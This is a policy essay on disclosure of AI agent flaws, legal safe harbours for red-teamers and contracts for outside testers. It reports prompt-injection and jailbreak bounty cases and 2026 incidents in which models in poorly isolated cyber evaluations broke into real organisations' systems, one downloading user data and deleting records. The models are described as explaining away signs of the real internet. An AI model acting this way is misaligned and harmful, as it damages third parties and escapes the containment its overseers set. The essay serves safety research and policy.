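Outside firms sometimes search several products at once. In September 2026 Manifold Security published eight flaws across seven coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and four were still unfixed, according to 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드·코덱스·커서 등 AI 에이전트 8건 결함, .git 설정으로 명령 몰래 실행*. Searching this way is efficient, but it depends on a company or a volunteer choosing to do it. Bounties encourage it somewhat, because each vendor may pay separately. Guan's three awards totaled $1,937, which he may have had to share.

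Anthropic's public bounty rules ask finders not to tell any third party about an Anthropic flaw until the company confirms in writing that they may. The same rules explicitly let researchers report similar flaws to other organisations, and the company promises never to restrict this. For example, if Google's agent has a similar flaw, a cautious finder can report it to Google without mentioning Anthropic's.

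Someone who finds a flaw in one product may not know which others to test, or may not have time. It would be easier to send the working attack to an organization that could try it on many agents and alert the affected vendors. Longpre and colleagues proposed something like this for AI flaws in general. The organization would need good security because it would hold a dangerous collection of attacks, but it would spare vendors from revealing their weaknesses directly to competitors.

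### Three rules about who learns what

| | Anthropic's private jailbreak bounty | Microsoft's coordinated disclosure | The concealment contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the attack first | Anthropic | Microsoft | The contest's organisers |
| Who else gets it | Nobody, unless Anthropic agrees | Anyone, once the finder publishes | Each lab gets attacks on its own models, and UK AISI and CAISI get all of them |
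| What the public gets | Whatever Anthropic publishes or allows others to publish | Details after a fix or an agreed delay | 95 attacks |

Anthropic's private bounty is the most secretive of these. Its non-disclosure terms cover the test questions, the classifiers, the models and jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. The programme is about biological weapons, which is a strong reason to keep a working jailbreak secret.

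This reason doesn't justify keeping a flaw from other labs. A universal jailbreak that Anthropic has blocked might still work on a competitor's model, and the person who found it would need permission to warn that competitor. Anthropic's public bounty lets participants warn other vendors, but the private bounty's terms include no such permission. An exception for confidential reports to other developers would reduce the risk of misuse without disclosing anything to the public.

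Microsoft's programmes use coordinated disclosure, which lets finders publish the details of a flaw after it is fixed. The prospect of publication gives the company a reason to hurry, and other vendors can eventually read the details. This works best when the fix has a definite date. If the vendor can only make a prompt injection less likely to succeed, the finder and the vendor may never agree that it has been fixed.

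A deadline would solve this, and Anthropic already sets deadlines when it reports flaws in other people's software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, it normally aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. The policy doesn't generally cover reports that outsiders make to Anthropic. Those outsiders have to wait for written confirmation, and the bounty rules set no deadline for it, although they also refer to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. Guan waited about six months from his first report, whereas Anthropic's default would have been 30 days if it had found a critical flaw like his in another company's agent.

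The concealment contest divides its results by recipient, not by date. Labs get what they need to repair their own models, the two government institutes can compare all the models, and outside researchers can study the 95 public attacks, about 1% of the 8,648 that succeeded.

The contest found that attacks that break one model often work on others, so this arrangement has a weakness: a lab that sees only the attacks on its own models may miss one that nobody happened to try on them. The institutes have the whole collection, so they could fill this gap by telling a lab that it has a problem and sending it the relevant attacks. A small company that builds an email assistant on someone else's model gets only the public examples unless a lab or an institute contacts it.

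The contest's rule seems the best of the three for agent hijacking attacks themselves. But users should still eventually hear about the flaw, as they would under coordinated disclosure, ideally by a fixed date.

### Publish the attack or keep quiet?

A published prompt injection is unusually easy to misuse because it may be a paragraph that someone can copy, while exploiting a conventional software flaw often takes programming skill. Many agents will also remain partly vulnerable to the injection after their developers respond.

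Attackers can act on very little information. In October 2026 the identifiers of two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, leaked before the repairs were ready. No technical details leaked, and the rumours gave the wrong severity score. The software developer Willison (2026) nevertheless reports that attack code was circulating by the night before the updates came out, and blames the leak. Some attackers may have found the flaws independently, but the case is a reason to have a repair ready before announcing anything.

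Keeping a flaw secret becomes riskier over time because attackers may discover it. Suppose 1,000 projects run an old, vulnerable version of an agent, and attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding the flaw. If nobody warns the projects, none will update. After a year, there is a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) that attackers have found the flaw, so on average 460 projects are open to attack. If the finder publishes everything, attackers learn of the flaw at once, but if 80% of the projects update before anyone attacks them, only 200 remain vulnerable.

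| | Average number of projects open to attack |
|---|---|
| Silence for 1 month | 50 |
| Silence for 4 months | 185 |
| Silence for 5 months | 226 |
| Silence for 12 months | 460 |
| Full publication, if 80% update | 200 |
| Full publication, if 20% update | 800 |

With these made-up numbers, silence is safer for about the first four months, and publication is safer after that. If only 20% of projects update, silence stays safer for more than two and a half years. The answer depends heavily on whether people act on a warning, which CVEs and advisories make more likely. It also depends on whether they can do anything useful. If a flaw has no repair, "update" would have to mean switching the agent off or reducing its permissions, which fewer people will do.

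In most cases the best option, which the comparison leaves out, is to publish the warning and withhold the attack. Users need to know which versions are vulnerable, what an attacker could do, and how to protect themselves, but not the exact wording of the attack. Other developers and trusted testers need that wording and can receive it privately. The PHP case suggests that even a bare warning carries some risk, but the risk is smaller once users have a fix to install.

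Never publishing attacks would make vendors' claims hard to check. Researchers need real examples to test whether a fix works, and without them customers may have only the company's word that a flaw was minor. If an attack hijacks an email or coding agent, publishing it some months after warning the vendor would usually be reasonable. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon is different, because the instructions could stay dangerous long after the developer has blocked the method.

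Someone can also prove what a report contained without publishing it, by publishing its hash, a short code computed from the text. Anyone who later sees the report can compute the code again and confirm that nobody has changed a word, but in practice they can't recover the text from the code. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company's public record of flaws it has found in other software can include the hash of a report that the company is withholding.

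Vendors could do the same for reports they receive. When a company rejects a finding as a duplicate, the hunter usually has to trust that an earlier report exists. If the company had published a hash of that report when it arrived, it could show the hunter the text after fixing the flaw, and the hunter could use the hash to check that the text was unaltered and came first.

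## What may testers lawfully do, and who answers for harm that a test causes?

A tester who reports a flaw also admits to attacking the product, so she needs to know beforehand whether the attack is allowed. The developer can't fully answer that, because an agent may reach websites and accounts that belong to other people. In 2026, several tests extended into the systems of companies that had never agreed to take part, which raised the question of who should pay for the damage.

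### How honest testing can break the rules

An AI company's terms of service are a contract with its users. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar attacks, whatever the attacker's motive. A company can close the account of a user who breaks its terms, or sue.

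Longpre and colleagues knew of four companies that had suspended accounts during public-interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who showed that its image generator had a plagiarism problem, and it gave no warning or explanation. A ban can also stop a researcher's other projects that rely on the same account.

Computer-misuse law is a more serious threat. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they were given. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to open a file doesn't exceed their access by opening it for a bad reason. That probably helps a tester who types jailbreaks into her own account, but it helps much less if she makes an agent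 open a stranger's mailbox, because she was never entitled to open it.

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and a developer might argue that a safety filter is such a lock. Researchers petitioned for an exemption for studies of generative AI, but the US Copyright Office advised against it in October 2024, largely because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over accounts rather than from Section 1201.

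When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued in court that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to build its case. This was a commercial dispute, not a claim against a safety researcher, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise a researcher against testing OpenAI's models.

Longpre and colleagues write that such fears might lead researchers to prefer milder attacks on text over attacks involving images or tool use. Their evidence is informal discussion among people who already did this work, so it leaves out anyone too worried to start. If they are right, legal uncertainty steers testers away from agents in particular, because agents use tools.

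### What a safe harbour covers

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers promise researchers a legal safe harbour and a technical one. Under the legal safe harbour, the company would treat good-faith research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that prohibit the research. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

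In return, testers would attack only in-scope systems and would follow coordinated disclosure, usually waiting 90 days before publishing. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

The most important condition is that the company shouldn't be the only judge of whether a tester acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question in their security safe harbours. Under such terms, a tester whose finding embarrasses the company has to trust it not to change its mind about her motives.

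Criminals could claim to be researchers, but this isn't much of a problem for the legal promise, because the protection depends on what the person did, which a court can examine afterwards. The technical promise is harder to keep, since a company has to decide whether to block an account while someone is using it. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profits vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. They admit that a company could exclude organisations that criticise it. A hobbyist with no institution would also have to rely on the appeal.

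Agents make the technical promise riskier. If a company agrees not to suspend an agent connected to a real mailbox and a payment card, other people could get hurt before anyone works out whether the tester was acting in good faith. Limiting the exemption to test accounts filled with invented data would be sensible.

A safe harbour also can't prevent a prosecution. GitHub, for example, promises that it won't pursue civil or criminal action over good-faith violations of its bounty policy and won't report them to law enforcement. But a prosecutor who learns of the test from someone else can still bring a case. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to protect testers too, especially since asking a model for certain images can be a crime in itself.

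### What has changed since 2024?

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, although the limits remained somewhat unclear. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre took the idea to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), noting that Congress encouraged companies to protect security researchers but not yet AI safety researchers. By February 2025, no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025).

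In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that companies can use to authorise testing of their AI systems. It accompanies an older statement for conventional security research. CyberScoop reports that the new statement also covers AI safety and unintended behaviour, which a security safe harbour might leave out.

It is unclear which AI developers have adopted HackerOne's AI statement. Anthropic and GitHub run bounties on the platform, but that doesn't necessarily mean they have accepted the statement, so a tester still has to read each company's terms.

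The Justice Department announced in 2022 that federal prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. This policy isn't a law, so a later administration could withdraw it. It also doesn't prevent private lawsuits or bind state prosecutors. The policy defines the research as testing for a security flaw, so someone who tests whether an agent gives biased hiring advice might not qualify.

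The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data while knowing that the access is unauthorised. As originally passed, it had no defence for well-meant research, so testers needed permission from whoever controlled the computer.

Each EU country has its own criminal law, but Directive 2013/40/EU sets common minimum rules on attacks against information systems. Its preamble exempts people without criminal intent, such as someone a company hires to test its own security. It also indicates that breaking terms of service shouldn't be the sole basis for a prosecution, which is reassuring for a tester who only violates a chatbot's usage policy. But a tester in Leeds who attacks a Californian company's agent through a German website may have to consider UK, US and German law.

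### Whose permission does an agent need?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a hidden instruction can make ChatGPT Agent forward a bank statement. If she hides the instruction in an email between two of her own accounts and uses a fake statement, the test affects hardly anyone else. If she hides it in a review on a real shopping site, the site's owner has not agreed to the test, and other people's agents may read the review too.

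OpenAI can promise not to sue her, but it can't make that promise for the shop, because authorisation has to come from whoever controls the system. The EU directive defines access "without right" as access that neither the owner, another right holder nor national law permits. Under the model text by Longpre and colleagues, if somebody else sues the researcher, the developer undertakes only to make it known that she acted in good faith. That could help her in court, but it wouldn't stop the case.

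If a bounty report to GitHub affects another company, GitHub may share the technical substance with that company, but only after GitHub has told the researcher and the company has committed not to take legal action against her. GitHub shares her identity only with her written permission. The drawback is that a company that refuses to commit may not receive details it needs to fix the problem.

The safest approach is to test on replicas of real services, as the Gray Swan contests did with simulated tools. But a replica may not behave like the real service, so a developer that wants realistic tests could ask the makers of popular connectors to join its safe harbour. It could then publish a list of the services that permit testing and any limits they set. The list would never cover the whole web, but testers could at least check whether a service was on it.

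Such a list only helps if the tester controls where the agent goes. In several tests in 2026, nobody did.

### Tests that reached real companies

Irregular is a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv. OpenAI listed it as an outside tester under its former name, Pattern Labs. In some of Irregular's exercises, an AI model tries to break into a made-up company's computers so that the developer can measure the model's hacking ability before release.

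Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest early account of how models got into the systems of real organisations during testing. Anthropic told the models in their prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular.

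Three developers that described incidents in Irregular's tests are compared below.

| Developer | Who was affected | Explanation of the set-up failure | How the developer learned of it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, and further third parties in a fourth incident | A misunderstanding with Irregular left internet access open | Its own review, which began on 23 July | 30 July, with the fourth incident added on 9 September |
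| Meta | One third-party service | A misconfiguration by Irregular | Irregular told it in late July | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | The same issue, according to Irregular | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. That was a different kind of failure, because OpenAI's models had found their own way out of a closed environment. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three affected organisations. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and three days later it was still trying to reach the third.

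The review covered 141,006 test runs but missed some that also had internet access. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that it had found while gathering records for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In at least one case, a model caused real harm by downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

Meta blamed its supplier, Irregular, more directly. According to Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given Meta's model internet access. Irregular replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and that no model had broken out of a sealed environment. It said it was writing a white paper on running such tests safely. Meta promised a full retrospective (Maundrill,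 2026, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*) but doesn't appear to have published one.

Google's case became public last. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports Google's confirmation that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular then confirmed that the breaches disclosed by Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were all part of one issue, and that it had told the developers in late July. (OpenAI's case in an Irregular test was separate from the Hugging Face break-in.)

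This makes Irregular's earlier refusal to say who else was affected look worse. On 7 August a reporter asked whether the three companies known by then were the only ones, and Irregular said only that its investigation was ongoing (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said it had already told Google by that date. If Irregular owed Google confidentiality, the contract was protecting a client's reputation at the public's expense.

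Private notice seems to have worked better. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told the other developers before the end of the month. If Anthropic's message prompted Irregular's warnings, they went out within a few days.

Other outside testers have also checked their records. METR (2026) announced in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. UK AISI, however, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. According to ComplexDiscovery, the institute said that the attempts failed and that it found no real-world harm.

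### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic resumed external cyber evaluations by 31 August, less than six weeks after it had stopped them. Internal evaluations had been on hold only briefly. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to four kinds of precaution:

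- Isolation: the environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation.
- Validation: the tester checks whether the model can escape, under close supervision, and confirms that the exercise has a solution. A model that can't solve the exercise may look for targets elsewhere.
- Scope: the prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. It tells the model not to use the internet, where the old prompts had claimed there was no internet to use.
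- Monitoring: software watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the test if the model leaves the permitted scope.

Some evaluations need internet access, as UK AISI's did. For these, Anthropic says it will work with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far.

Live monitoring is probably the biggest improvement. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test records after the tests had finished. Six of the 141,006 runs in its July review had led to a break-in. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of those six (1 − 0.99^6), and even a 10% sample would have missed all of them more than half the time. Checking the connection before the test would have taken much less work than reading thousands of records afterwards.

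Anthropic also applies these rules to its own tests, which is fair given its part in the failure. But the published rules set no deadline for telling an affected organisation and don't cover who pays for the damage. Anthropic may have agreed on both privately with its testers.

### How much of the fault was the tester's?

Constantin argues that one misconfigured environment is a supplier-management problem, unlike four labs independently losing control of their models. She is right that four announcements made one fault look like four. But the developers supplied the models, and a model that had stopped after detecting signs of a real target would have done less harm.

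In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgement in September after a longer investigation, concluding that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. It also wrote that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

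Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment. Both conclusions can be true. A tester who leaves a connection open has made a mistake, and a developer makes that mistake more harmful by supplying a reckless model without its usual safeguards. Meta blamed Irregular's configuration, so its account covered only the tester's mistake.

METR is investigating Anthropic's four incidents independently, with access to records and to staff, who may share confidential information. The first agreement was for eight weeks, which would have ended in early November if it started when Anthropic announced it. METR doesn't seem to have published its findings yet. The findings should help show who could have noticed the problem earlier. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, has also asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unusual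 traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the network logs (Casar, 2026).

### What should the contract require?

The contracts between Irregular and its clients don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell who has agreed to pay whom. Such a contract wouldn't bind the organisations that the models entered, which could still sue the developer, the tester or both. It would mainly determine how those two divided the cost. Criminal law is hard to apply because unauthorised-access offences generally require intent or knowledge, and apparently nobody meant the models to leave the exercise. Negligence seems the more likely basis for a claim.

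A reasonable contract might divide the duties like this:

| Duty | Developer | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | States in writing whether the test needs the internet, and sees proof of isolation before supplying the model | Builds the environment, tests it before each evaluation and keeps the results |
| Monitoring | Watches what the model writes and does, and can cut off access | Watches the network traffic, and can stop the test |
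| Notice | Checks its other tests for the same fault | Tells the developer and anyone affected within 24 hours |
| Compensation | Pays the affected organisation first | Repays the developer, up to a limit, if it broke one of its duties |

The written statement about internet access is worth including because Anthropic and Irregular evidently had different ideas about that access. Splitting the monitoring makes sense because each party can see something that the other may not. The model usually runs on the developer's servers, while the tester controls the network around it. Each should be able to stop the test alone, since a tester who has to wait for the developer's permission may lose hours.

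Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents, which had gone unnoticed for months. Although three days was quick by comparison, an organisation may need to replace its passwords at once, and may also have to decide whether to inform its own users. HackerOne notes that some privacy laws are unclear about what counts as a reportable data breach, and suggests that a statement authorising the research may help to distinguish it from a breach. Such a statement wouldn't have helped here, because the organisations hadn't authorised any testing.

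The tester should be free to warn affected organisations without the developer's approval, whatever the confidentiality clause covers. The contract should also let the tester warn other clients who use the same environment. Public disclosure can wait until the affected organisations have secured their systems, but it needs a deadline so that developers can't wait to see whether anyone finds out.

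Compensation is harder to divide, because limiting the tester's liability also gives it less reason to be careful. Suppose a safety check that costs $5,000 would remove a 1% chance of an accident that would cost other people $2 million. The check saves $20,000 on average, so it is worth doing. If the contract limits the tester's share to $200,000, the tester saves only $2,000 on average and would lose money by paying for the check. The developer, which would bear the other $1.8 million, saves $18,000 on average, so it should pay for the check or insist on it.

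Removing the limit on liability would give testers a stronger incentive to be careful, but few could pay a large claim. Irregular raised $80 million in 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery. University labs and independent researchers have far less money, so unlimited liability would leave the work to a few large firms. One company's mistake has already affected four developers because they shared a tester.

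The developer should pay first because it usually has more money, chose the tester, and decided to supply a model with fewer safeguards. If the model gets into another organisation's database during a test, that organisation should be able to recover its costs without first working out whether the developer or the tester left the connection open.
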